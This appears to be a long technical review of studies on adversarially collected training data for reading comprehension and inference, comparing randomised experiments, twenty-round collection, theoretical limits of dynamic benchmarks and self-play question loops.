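On all twelve tests, BERT scored higher when trained on standard questions than when trained on fooling questions, and on seven the gap was more than 10 points. RoBERTa did so on eleven. Kaushik and colleagues describe results on Natural Questions as comparable, which is true of RoBERTa trained on the random adversarial set. But by their figures, training on fooling questions instead of standard ones lowered scores on that test by 6 points for RoBERTa and by 11 for BERT and ELECTRA.

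Most of the loss comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. On average, BERT lost 3 points when random adversarial questions replaced standard ones, and nearly 7 more when only the fooling questions remained. RoBERTa lost about 1 point and then nearly 5 more. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the adversarial process may matter more than success at fooling the model. This fits the gains on adversarial tests better than it fits these losses.

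Wrong reference answers may explain part of the damage. Checkers reviewed only a sample of the questions, and questions with a wrong or doubtful reference answer tend to be overrepresented among those that fool the model. One question that fooled BERT, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", asks two things and has no single answer to mark in the passage. A random sample of the same writer's questions contains a smaller share of such questions.

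DROP is the exception. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on randomly sampled adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on standard ones, the largest gain in the table. ELECTRA gained nearly 4 points, and BERT gained nothing. DROP's question writers also worked against a model, so Kaushik and colleagues treat the result as another case of adversarial data helping on adversarial tests. It also fits the ANLI results, where the biggest improvement was in numerical reasoning.

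The figures for BERT and ELECTRA should be treated with caution. On the RelationExtraction test, BERT's standard deviation was 8.2 points after training on fooling questions and 1.2 after training on standard ones. The collection method also cannot explain some of the variation. BERT scored 17.1% on BioASQ after training on the standard questions that match the ELECTRA sets, half of the 35.1% in the table, although the same group of writers had produced both sets of standard questions. RoBERTa's results deserve the most weight because its scores in the same comparison were close (43.7% and 41.3%) and its runs differed little from one another. They show the same pattern as BERT's, with smaller losses. RoBERTa's average loss from training on fooling questions instead of standard ones was 2.3 points when ELECTRA was the adversary, compared with 5.9 for the BERT sets.

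### Mixing in the original data

Because few people would train a system on adversarial questions alone, Kaushik and colleagues also added each new set to the 23,100 original questions from Natural Questions. The table gives the average exact-match score over the twelve MRQA tests. It leaves out ELECTRA because most of its published results for mixed training are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.

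| Model | Original questions only | Plus questions that fooled BERT | Plus random adversarial questions | Plus standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.2 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa | 46.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |

Mixing narrows the gap between random adversarial and standard questions to less than 2 points for BERT and less than 1 for RoBERTa, but it helps less with the fooling questions. RoBERTa would have done better on these tests without the fooling questions.

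On the adversarial tests the order is reversed. After training on the original data alone, RoBERTa scored 15.7% on the questions written against it. Adding standard questions raised that to 16.1%, random adversarial questions to 24.6% and fooling questions to 25.2%. The random adversarial questions seem to offer the best trade-off in the study. Compared with adding the same number of standard questions, they lowered the average score across the MRQA tests by 0.7 points and raised the score on the hardest adversarial test by 8.5. Kaushik and colleagues are right to stress the lack of a clear benefit under domain shift, but their results for the strongest model give fair support to mixing in adversarial questions, including those that failed to fool the model.

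Mixing in the original data also preserves performance on the original task. RoBERTa trained only on the original questions scored 73.5% on held-out questions of the same kind. When trained on any one of the new sets alone, it scored between 41% and 51%, and the new standard questions lowered its score nearly as much as the adversarial ones. When the original data was mixed in, it scored within a point of 73.5% with each of the three new sets.

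### How the questions changed

Because the study randomly assigned writers to conditions, differences between the questions can be attributed to the presence of the model. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in the three development sets for BERT, each with 1,130 questions.

| Question begins with | Fooled BERT | Random adversarial | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
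| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Writers in the standard group asked questions such as which company released *The Dark Side of the Moon*. The researchers suggest that BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, and that writers who noticed this stopped asking for them. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model then removed most of the remaining "when" questions. The ELECTRA sets show the same shift, with 223 date questions in the standard set, 157 in the random adversarial set and 86 in the set that fooled the model.

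The researchers also sorted 100 questions from each set by the type of answer. For BERT, 7 of the standard questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of those that fooled the model. The difference between 7 and 11 could easily be chance. The fooling set also had fewer numerical questions than the random set, which is odd if BERT struggled with numbers. Perhaps the question writers expected numbers to be hard for BERT, and it handled them better than they thought. For ELECTRA the counts were 10, 9 and 8, in the same order, so numerical questions became more common only when BERT was the adversary.

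This offers a simple explanation for the losses. A model trained on the fooling set sees a third as many "when" questions as one trained on standard data, and is then tested on data full of dates and names. It has had less practice at questions that people often ask, but it has not learned anything false about language. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), by people who had written such questions for a shared task, cites the same shift as evidence that adversarial data are a different kind of data, and mentions mixing in standard data as a possible remedy. Another remedy, proposed by Kaushik and colleagues, is to have workers edit a given question until the model fails, so that the mix of topics stays closer to the original.

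The incentives also led some workers to ignore the instruction not to ask about the form of the text. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest in the passage. Checkers removed most of these questions, but a few remain in the published data.

### A second randomised study points the other way

The best evidence against Kaushik and colleagues comes from a similar experiment. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages with or without an adversary, and also paid a bonus for fooling it. They wanted to know whether a program that drafts questions could speed up the writing, but two of their twenty set-ups went without this help and so directly compare the two methods. They trained an ELECTRA model on the 2,000 questions from each of these two set-ups.

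Models trained on the adversarial questions scored slightly lower on SQuAD, with an F1 of 85.0 against 85.7, but 6 to 10 points higher on the tests from *Beat the AI*. On MRQA, where Kaushik and colleagues had found losses, the adversarially trained models averaged 58.8 against 52.0 and scored higher on all twelve tests. Their advantage was 20 points on SearchQA, 15 on DROP and almost nothing on MRQA's SQuAD test. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set raised both MRQA averages, to 60.1 for the adversarial set and 56.1 for the other.

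Bartolo and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, although they trained ELECTRA, whose results in the earlier study varied by as much as 9 points from run to run. The twelve wins out of twelve are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all twelve scores come from the same trained model. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. In fifteen other set-ups, writers facing the adversary had suggestions from a question generator, and models trained on their data scored between 54.5 and 58.4 on MRQA. Models trained on the three sets from standard writers with the same kind of help scored lower, between 53.2 and 54.3.

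The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. The adversary in the second study had been trained on SQuAD, earlier adversarial questions and machine-written questions, and was very hard to fool. Checkers confirmed an error on only 1.86% of the adversarial questions, compared with 0.63% of the standard ones. The adversarial training set therefore contained few questions that the model had failed, whereas BERT had failed most of the questions in the first study's random adversarial set. The second study also had three checkers review each question. It suggests that trying to fool a strong model can improve what people write even when they nearly always fail, and that the losses in the first study came partly from concentrating on a weaker model's errors, some of which were doubtful. Neither study tested this explanation by varying these conditions one at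 a time.

The extra effort was small. Writers facing the adversary took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, and standard writers took 57.2.

### Objections to the study

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed adversaries, which writers could fool with the same trick again and again. Their conclusion is therefore limited to one-round collection, but that still covers many of the adversarial datasets in use at the time. A 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues tested whether retraining the adversaries prevents this repetition.

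Small training sets do not explain why the gains appeared mainly on adversarial tests. The sets had 11,300 and 14,600 questions, compared with SQuAD's 107,785, and a model might need more examples to learn a rare skill. But Bartolo and colleagues found their advantage with 2,000 questions, and they note that the benefits of adversarial data had proved larger when training data were scarce, so small sets should have favoured the adversarial side. A larger set might help an adversarially trained model make up for having had less practice with names and dates, but it might also help a standard model with numerical questions.

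Another reply is that the tests may contain the same shortcuts as the standard training data, because most of the MRQA questions came from people who saw no model. A model that had learned to pick the only date in a passage would then do well for the wrong reason, and a model trained out of this habit would score worse. DROP gives this reply some support, because it is the only test in the group whose question writers worked with a model, and adversarial data helped most there. HotpotQA does not support it, because its makers also used a model's predictions to select examples, yet standard data did better on that test.

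Two things count against the reply. First, the tests are varied, and exam setters, quiz writers and people typing queries into a search engine are unlikely to share all the habits of paid workers who write five questions about a paragraph. Second, Bartolo and colleagues found gains from adversarial data on the same twelve tests, so the tests do not inherently favour standard data. The reply still has some force because neither study measured how far its models relied on shortcuts. A model could score lower on TriviaQA because it lost practice or because it lost a shortcut, and the remedy would differ. But whatever the cause, lower scores on search queries and trivia matter to anyone who wants a system to answer the questions people ask.

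### Comparisons in other tasks

Extractive questions about Wikipedia are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised comparison with multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of text, including children's stories, magazine articles, school exams and the arguments used in law school admission tests. Workers earned $2.00 per question, and those in the adversarial group got another $1.00 if the question fooled UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets. After three failed attempts, they could submit the question anyway. Each group wrote 2,170 questions.

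The adversarial questions were harder than the standard ones even for models not used to collect them. Eight versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later transformer, averaged 81.6% on the standard questions and 67.4% on the adversarial ones. People's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. UnifiedQA, the model used in the collection, fell from 72.4% to 27.1%, so the average drop for the other models was about a third as large. The pattern held for all seven kinds of text, which suggests that the method can produce hard questions from text other than Wikipedia.

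Difficult questions are not necessarily useful for training, and this study gives only indirect evidence about training. Sugawara and colleagues trained DeBERTa on questions from other sources, then tested it on the source they had left out. Accuracy rose slightly on standard questions but did not rise significantly on adversarial ones. They had planned to treat a large rise as a sign that the questions contain simple patterns a model can exploit, so the result would suggest that the adversarial questions contain fewer of them. But it could also mean that the training questions taught the model little that helps with hard questions about a new kind of text.

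In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) collected 28,522 questions about pictures, each of which had fooled the winner of a 2020 contest. One asks how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie. Further training on the adversarial validation questions raised the accuracy of VisualBERT, a model for images and text, from 28.7% to 33.1% on the adversarial test, and the similar ViLBERT gained 5.5 points. People scored 91.2%. These gains show that adversarial training data help on tests from the same collection, but the project had no parallel group writing questions without a model, so we can't tell whether standard questions would have helped as much.

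All of these experiments used models from 2021 or earlier. There is no known controlled comparison of adversarial and standard human-written training data for the large language models of 2024 to 2026. The effects may differ in size for these models, since RoBERTa, the steadiest of the models Kaushik and colleagues tested, lost less performance than BERT. A current model that already answers questions about dates and names well may lose little from a training set with few of them, and may also gain less from questions that fooled BERT.

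## The long-run case: adversarial data pay off after many rounds

Kaushik and colleagues ran one round of writing against fixed models, and Nie and colleagues ran three rounds with retraining. Wallace and colleagues argue that such short runs miss most of the benefit. Writers find only some of a model's weaknesses in each round, so examples collected over many rounds should cover far more of the task. To test this, they ran twenty rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, knew of no longer project. Their mathematical model gives reasons to doubt that the gains continue indefinitely.

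### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The task was natural language inference, with only ten premise paragraphs. In every round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses under each of three conditions: no model, a fixed adversary, and a retrained adversary. Other workers checked the labels. After twenty rounds, each condition had 11,000 examples, about 1,100 per paragraph.

Experts wrote a test set of about 1,000 further examples on the same ten paragraphs, with no model in the loop. This addresses a complaint about earlier studies, whose adversarial tests favoured adversarial training data almost by construction.

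Models trained on the standard data did best for the first four rounds, then fell behind. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained-adversary condition labelled 84.4% of the test correctly and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. People scored 93.2%. These figures imply that the standard model got about 79% right (its error rate was 15.6% / 0.74 = 21.1%). On that estimate, training on the adversarial data closed a little over a third of the gap between the standard model and people.

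Researchers who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that adversarial collection hurts. This fits the argument that short studies underrate the method, but the amount of data grew along with the rounds, so the result doesn't show that the number of rounds is what matters. Four rounds here produced only 2,200 examples per condition, whereas a single round of Adversarial NLI produced up to 100,000. Bartolo and colleagues found an advantage for adversarial questions with a training set of 2,000, so the crossover point varies with the task and the adversary.

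Wallace and colleagues compared the models with McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A gap of 5.5 points on 1,000 examples means that b − c is 55. The two models made about 156 and 211 errors, so b + c can't exceed 367, and the statistic is at least 55² / 367 = 8.2. The gap between the retrained-adversary data and the standard data is therefore too large to be an accident of which test examples the experts happened to write. The test has nothing to say about how the result would vary with other writers or other paragraphs.

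The adversarial examples also cost about twice as much each. The study compares equal numbers of examples, but the money spent on 11,000 adversarial examples could have bought about 22,000 standard ones, which might close some of the gap. The price difference may also widen, since Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise through successive rounds.

### A different model, and fewer cues

Data written to fool one model may help only that model. Wallace and colleagues therefore also trained ALBERT, a transformer that had not been used to collect the data. They trained a hypothesis-only model to check for artifacts.

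| Condition during writing | ALBERT, expert test | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 83.1% | 75.4% |
| Fixed adversary | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| Retrained adversary | 85.8% | 69.7% |

The datasets rank in the same order with ALBERT as before, so the benefit carries over to another model, but it is smaller. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the retrained-adversary data than with standard data, compared with 26% in the main comparison. Having any adversary at all added 1.5 points, and retraining it added another 1.2. These steps are too small to trust individually. The 1.2-point gap, 12 examples in 1,000, would pass McNemar's test only if one version of ALBERT was right and the other wrong on fewer than 38 examples, which is unlikely for models trained on different data. The full gap of 2.7 points would pass if that number was below about 190, which is plausible.

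The hypothesis-only scores show the same limit on what retraining contributes. Using an adversary reduced giveaway cues enough to lower hypothesis-only accuracy by about six points, but retraining the adversary lowered it no further. A model that never saw the paragraph still labelled about seven in ten of the adversarial examples correctly. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge of the subject matter. There are only ten paragraphs, so a model that reads thousands of hypotheses about them can learn much of their content, and a new hypothesis that contradicts most of the earlier ones is probably false.

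Retraining might have mattered more for variety. Wallace and colleagues report that the dynamic data used a wider range of words and sentence structures than the standard data, and that its examples were more complex and difficult. Shirali and colleagues, drawing on an earlier essay by Bowman and Dahl, worry that adversarial collection fills a dataset with oddities and crowds out the ordinary cases a model also needs. Kaushik and colleagues had seen something like this when their writers stopped asking about dates. Twenty rounds of retraining seem to have avoided the problem, at least for vocabulary and syntax.

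### What a test on the same paragraphs measures

The gains did not carry over to HANS, the word-overlap test, or to the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which uses kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data. Models trained under all three conditions scored about the same on each.

This result deserves as much weight as the 26%. The expert test uses the same paragraphs as the training data, but different people write the hypotheses, for a different purpose. It therefore measures whether a training set covers the many things one can ask about a given text. With 1,100 examples per paragraph, the study approximates collecting adversarial data densely over everything a model will read, which is the sense of "the limit" in the study. HANS and mismatched MNLI change the text as well, so they measure whether what a model learned about ten paragraphs carries over to text it has never seen. The study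 found no benefit on either.

Dense coverage is expensive to extend. At 1,100 examples per passage, the roughly 163,000 training examples in Adversarial NLI would cover only about 150 passages. Covering the 10,000 passages in Kaushik and colleagues' pool would take 11 million examples, which would cost $11 million at the $1.00 per example that Kiela and colleagues estimated for Adversarial NLI.

The null result may have occurred because ten paragraphs are too few for a model to learn general skills, in which case a project with many rounds and many paragraphs could still succeed. Or the dynamic data may have taught general skills that don't improve scores on these two tests. HANS covers one family of shortcuts, and MNLI's hypotheses contain their own cues, which a model trained on cue-poor data has less practice using. A test written by the same experts on ten new paragraphs would separate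 these explanations better than either benchmark.

This result is still better for adversarial data than that of the single-round study, in which Kaushik and colleagues found worse performance on most tests from other sources. Here the dynamic data did not hurt performance on outside tests, and they improved it on ordinary questions about familiar text. The expert test is much like the task of a system that has to answer questions about a small, stable body of text, such as a set of manuals.

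### Why three rounds can be nearly as good as thirty

Shirali and colleagues asked whether such a process should, in principle, keep improving. In their model, D stands for all the inputs that matter, weighted by how often they occur. Model builders train a classifier h₀ on a starting dataset D₀. Writers find the inputs in D that h₀ gets wrong, and the builders train h₁ on an equal mix of D₀ and those errors. Each later dataset gives equal weight to D₀ and to the errors of every earlier classifier. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each input.

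Most of the assumptions are generous. The writers find every error, the data are unlimited, the labels are correct, and some classifier of the chosen type gets every input right. The exception is that each classifier may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of the dataset it was trained on.

If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would be right on every example that any earlier one got wrong, so no two would share an error, and a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

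When ε is above zero, the errors can overlap, but only a little. Take the simplest case, where D₀ matches D:

- h₀ is wrong on at most ε of all inputs.
- Half of h₁'s data consists of h₀'s errors. A classifier that is wrong on ε of its data could have all its mistakes in one half, so h₁ is wrong on at most 2ε of h₀'s errors and on at most 2ε of all inputs.
- h₂'s data has three equal parts, so by the same reasoning it is wrong on at most 3ε of the errors of h₀ and of those of h₁.

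The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong. h₀ and h₁ are both wrong on at most 2ε² of inputs, h₀ and h₂ on at most 3ε², and h₁ and h₂ on at most 6ε², so the vote is wrong on at most 11ε². This bound is 0.11% when ε is 1% and 2.75% when ε is 5%. Once ε exceeds about 9%, the bound is no better than the error of h₀ alone. If D₀ is a poor match for D, the bound gains a further term that grows with the mismatch.

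Later rounds have no such guarantee. Suppose ε is 10% and each classifier is wrong on 5% of all inputs. One in twenty of its errors falls on the same small set of hard cases, which make up 0.25% of all inputs, and the rest fall on new inputs each time. When writers collect a classifier's errors, only 5% of what they find are hard cases, so the next classifier can get all of them wrong and stay within its 10% allowance. This can continue for twenty rounds, and because every classifier gets the hard cases wrong, the vote does too. The general theorem covers three or more rounds. However the organisers weight the rounds and the votes, there are conditions under which the vote's error stays at ε²/8 or more.

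Forgetting adds to the problem, because by the tenth classifier, the errors of any one earlier classifier make up a tenth of the data. With ε at 10%, the tenth classifier could get all of those examples wrong and still be within the allowed error rate.

The theorem shows only that a process can stall, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop to see how often it does. They used CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They kept only examples that a base model had labelled correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and at each round gave more weight to the examples the latest classifier missed. They ran this 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. On average, the classifiers' vote never reached zero error, and on CIFAR-10 the runs that started better stayed better.

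They also measured how closely each run resembled the theoretical trap, in which classifiers fail on the same hard cases. In one set of runs, resemblance at round 4 correlated with the final error at 0.46, and in the other, resemblance at round 6 correlated with it at 0.68. The vote's error at those rounds predicted the final error poorly. An organiser could therefore learn more about a project's prospects by checking whether successive models fail on the same examples than by watching the overall score. The classifiers were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and nobody wrote new examples, so the simulations are weak evidence of how creative human writers would fare.

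The theory also does little to explain the improvement Wallace and colleagues measured. If ε were 15.6%, the error rate of their best model, the floor of ε²/8 would be 0.3%, far below the 6.8% of test examples that people got wrong, so their models had plenty of room to improve. Wallace and colleagues also trained a single model on all the data instead of taking a vote, and their data were finite, which the theory ignores. In practice, the number of examples and the quality of the labels are likely to limit a project long before it reaches the floor.

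### Ways around the floor

Nesting the process can lower the error floor. Shirali and colleagues treat a three-round run, with its vote, as a single classifier and have writers look for its errors. They combine three such runs, nine rounds in all, with a second vote. The error then falls to the order of ε³ instead of ε², and a matching lower bound shows that this design can't guarantee a lower order of error. Running nine separate rounds in parallel would not achieve the same result, since the writers might return similar errors each time.

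Boosting, an established method for combining weak classifiers, has no such floor. It raises the weight of an example every time a classifier gets it wrong, so a case that every classifier misses soon dominates the data. In the loop above, the hard cases remain 5% of the errors found no matter how many rounds are run. Under boosting, the error after t rounds is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t / 2). With ε at 10%, that is 0.17% after 20 rounds and 0.0003% after 40. Shirali and colleagues nonetheless consider boosting impractical here, because the organisers would have to compute a weight for every possible input and draw new examples in those proportions.

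*Escaping Collapse* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for language models that learn from labelled answers over repeated rounds. Its method also focuses on prompts that are difficult for the model. The number of rounds needed to reduce the error to ε grows with log(1/ε)/β, where β measures how much better the labeller is than one who always gives a wrong answer, so a poor labeller slows the process but doesn't stop it.

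### Wrong labels accumulate

Disputed labels are a more serious threat than the floor. Shirali and colleagues consider a case in which a fraction δ of the inputs have random labels. Every classifier fails on about half of these inputs, so writers who look for failures keep finding them. Suppose 4% of inputs have random yes-or-no labels and a classifier is also wrong on 1% of the rest. It then fails on about 3% of all inputs, and about two-thirds of those failures come from the random labels. The theorem shows that when δ is larger than ε, noise makes up a substantial share of the training data for a number of rounds that grows with δ/ε. As models improve, noise makes up more of the examples that fool them, because ordinary errors become rarer while the disputed ones remain.

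People seem to behave as the theorem assumes. In Adversarial NLI, checkers rejected a larger share of the model's apparent errors after the first round. For *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) had people write questions to stump large language models. The writers sometimes resorted to tricks, producing ambiguous or subjective questions that confused people as well as machines. Writers in the twentieth round of a project would feel the same pressure to use tricks.

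### Many rounds since 2022

No later study with human writers is known to have run for as many as twenty rounds. In recent long runs, one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. Unlike in adversarial collection, nobody checks the labels by hand, and the model that writes the questions is usually rewarded most for those of medium difficulty. But these runs do show what happens when a loop continues for many rounds on unchecked data.

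Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero, a system of this kind, for ten rounds of mathematics with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to a peak of 49.1% in round 3, then ended 11.6 points below its starting value. Using a much stronger model as judge, they found that 76.5% of the questions in round 1 were valid, meaning that they made sense and had an answer, but only 39.5% were valid by round 5. R-Zero trains on questions that get the same answer from the model about half the time, and this filter lowered the valid share to 27.6%. A question with a missing condition produces inconsistent answers, so it can pass the filter as if it were usefully difficult.

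To test whether the invalid questions caused harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model averaged 49.9% when trained on the repaired set and 46.5% when trained on the unrepaired one. This is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline, though the 3.4-point gap doesn't account for all of it.

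The questions were also repetitive. In a sample of 200 from round 5, three types of problem made up 59.5%, often with only the wording or numbers changed. R-Zero's repetition penalty compared words and split the most common type into 22 groups. When Li and colleagues added checks for validity and for repeated problem types, scores kept rising and were highest in round 10, at 5.8 points above the starting model and 17.3 above R-Zero.

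The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, rewarded a question writer for questions about images that a model could answer only with software tools. Over three rounds, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 36.6% to 43.7%. In longer runs, scores peaked by round 6 and then declined, and the accuracy of the generated questions fell from 68.5% to 43.6% by round 8.

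In the twenty-round study, Wallace and colleagues had other people check the labels throughout, and the data grew more varied with retraining. The machine loops with neither safeguard lost their early gains within a few rounds, while the one that added both was still improving at the tenth round. The comparison is indirect, since the tasks, models and rewards all differ.

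## How much the result depends on the model used during collection

An adversarial dataset reflects the errors of the model used to collect it, but the models later trained on it are usually different and often better. In the twenty-round study, the data also helped ALBERT, which was not used during collection, though less than they helped the main model. *Beat the AI*, by Bartolo and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on the choice of adversary. It repeats one collection procedure against three models of increasing strength.

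### Three adversaries, one procedure

The adversaries were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, and workers wrote questions about SQuAD passages. A worker earned $2.00 for a session of up to five questions that beat the model under the 40% rule. Only questions that fooled the adversary were kept, so these sets correspond to the fooling sets of Kaushik and colleagues, not their random ones. Each adversary yielded 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions, for a total of 36,000. The project cost about $27,000.

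| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that fooled the adversary | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per session | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Questions that other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| People's F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa's gap to a perfect SQuAD score was a third smaller than BERT's, but writers fooled it almost as often. The writers' success rates count the model's errors before anyone checked them. Multiplying these rates by the share of answerable questions gives rough fooling rates of 52%, 40% and 36%.

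Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer. They removed unanswerable questions from the validation and test sets but did not run this check on the training sets. If the training questions are similar, about 12% of those written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa would fail it. Some of these are probably valid but hard.

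The question writers also moved away from SQuAD's style. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. As the adversary got stronger, more questions required outside knowledge or combining several facts.

### Some of the difficulty belongs to a single training run

Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had an exact match score of zero on the test questions written against them, because the collection rule kept only questions they answered incorrectly. The retrained copies scored 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa, and scores on the validation questions were similar.

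These scores understate the share of questions whose difficulty depends on the training run. If every run had an even chance of getting such a question right, a new copy of the model would answer only half of them correctly, so BERT's score of 18.9% would mean that about 38% of its questions were of this kind. This is only a rough estimate, because the chance will vary between real questions.

In ANLI's first round, BERT's accuracy rose from 0.0% to 44.2% after training on the new data, but some of that rise would probably have come from retraining alone. Bartolo and colleagues' figures allow a fairer comparison. On new questions that had fooled BERT, the original model had an F1 of 5.3, copies retrained on SQuAD averaged 29.4, and a BERT trained on 10,000 questions of the same kind reached 47.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining, but the adversarial data added more than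 18 points.

### A weak adversary can teach a stronger model

The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on 10,000 questions from each source, averaged over ten runs. The SQuAD questions in the first row come from the same passages as the adversarial ones.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
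| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, training on data collected against the much weaker BiDAF worked about as well as training on data collected against RoBERTa itself. The scores were 39.9 and 41.0, a difference smaller than the typical spread between runs. BERT did slightly better on these questions after training on BiDAF's set (42.5) than on RoBERTa's (41.2). An adversarial dataset can therefore stay useful for training after its adversary is out of date.

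Bartolo and colleagues say SQuAD can be seen as a limiting case of adversarial collection, in which the model always answers wrongly and every question is accepted. Switching from SQuAD to training questions collected against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on the hardest test by 17.8 points, and using RoBERTa as the adversary instead of BiDAF raised it by another 1.1. Most of the benefit seems to come from discouraging questions that repeat the passage's wording, which even a weak model can do. But all three adversaries were trained on SQuAD, so they probably shared many weaknesses, and the result might not hold for adversaries trained on different data.

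Training on BiDAF's set also gave the best score on DROP. DROP was itself collected with BiDAF as the adversary, and 60% of its sampled questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two things was larger. Comparisons made up 11% of the sampled questions that fooled BiDAF, but only 1% of those that fooled BERT and 3% of those that fooled RoBERTa. Writers apparently found that BiDAF was bad at comparisons, and the questions they wrote prepared other models for DROP.

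### Stronger adversaries cost more on ordinary questions

RoBERTa's score on SQuAD fell as the adversary used during collection got stronger, from 82.8 to 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1. BERT's scores were nearly the same (82.7, 80.6, 75.7 and 71.7). On Natural Questions, both models scored higher when trained on the set collected with BiDAF than when trained on the SQuAD set, but their scores then declined as the adversary improved. A weak adversary thus gave large gains on adversarial tests with little loss elsewhere, and a stronger one increased that loss while adding almost no further gain.

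Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions become less like ordinary ones as writers work harder to beat the model. They also consider whether BERT and RoBERTa are too limited to learn from data designed to beat them, in which case a better model might learn more from the set written against RoBERTa. Unconfirmed answers are another possible explanation, since they were most common in that set. The experiment can't separate these causes.

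Adding the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions to the adversarial sets removed the loss. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD alone, and between 86.5 and 86.7 with any adversarial set added. On questions that had fooled RoBERTa, the strongest adversary now gave the best training data. Scores were 42.4 with the BiDAF set, 43.7 with the BERT set and 45.9 with the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues think that a model trained only on the RoBERTa set overfits to its peculiar examples, and that ordinary questions counteract this.

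A strong adversary does not always worsen results. In *Models in the Loop*, writers almost never fooled the adversary, yet training on their questions improved results on all twelve outside tests. That project kept questions whether or not they fooled the model, whereas *Beat the AI* kept only those that did. A stronger adversary probably does more harm when only successful questions are kept, because the few that get past it are the most unusual and the most likely to have doubtful answers.

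### A model that could not learn from its own errors

BiDAF scored lower after training only on 10,000 questions that had fooled it than after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. It scored 11.6 instead of 15.7 on new questions that had fooled it, and 20.9 instead of 54.3 on SQuAD. Training on the questions written against BERT or RoBERTa gave BiDAF no better a score on SQuAD, though the RoBERTa questions raised its DROP score from 8.6 to 22.9.

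The most likely reason is that BiDAF, unlike the other two models, learns question answering mostly from the question-answer pairs. Ten thousand pairs is little training data for such a model, and adversarial questions contain fewer of the simple patterns it can learn quickly. When Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD set, BiDAF gained 3 to 9 points on the adversarial tests and lost less than a point on SQuAD. Even with all three adversarial sets added, it scored 27.0 on questions that had fooled it, compared with 71.0 for BERT.

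Whether adversarial data help depends on both the model trained on them and the model that writers tried to fool during collection. Kaushik and colleagues pointed this out and compared it to a known problem in active learning.

### The same problem in active learning

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label. It starts from a small labelled set, scores a pool of unlabelled texts and asks for labels on the ones it finds most informative, often those about which it is most uncertain. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predictions,

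H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y. With two labels, a model that gives each a 50% probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that is 90% sure has 0.33, so the first text gets labelled sooner. Burr Settles, the author of a standard survey of the field, warned in 2009 that such a training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it", as *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) recounts.

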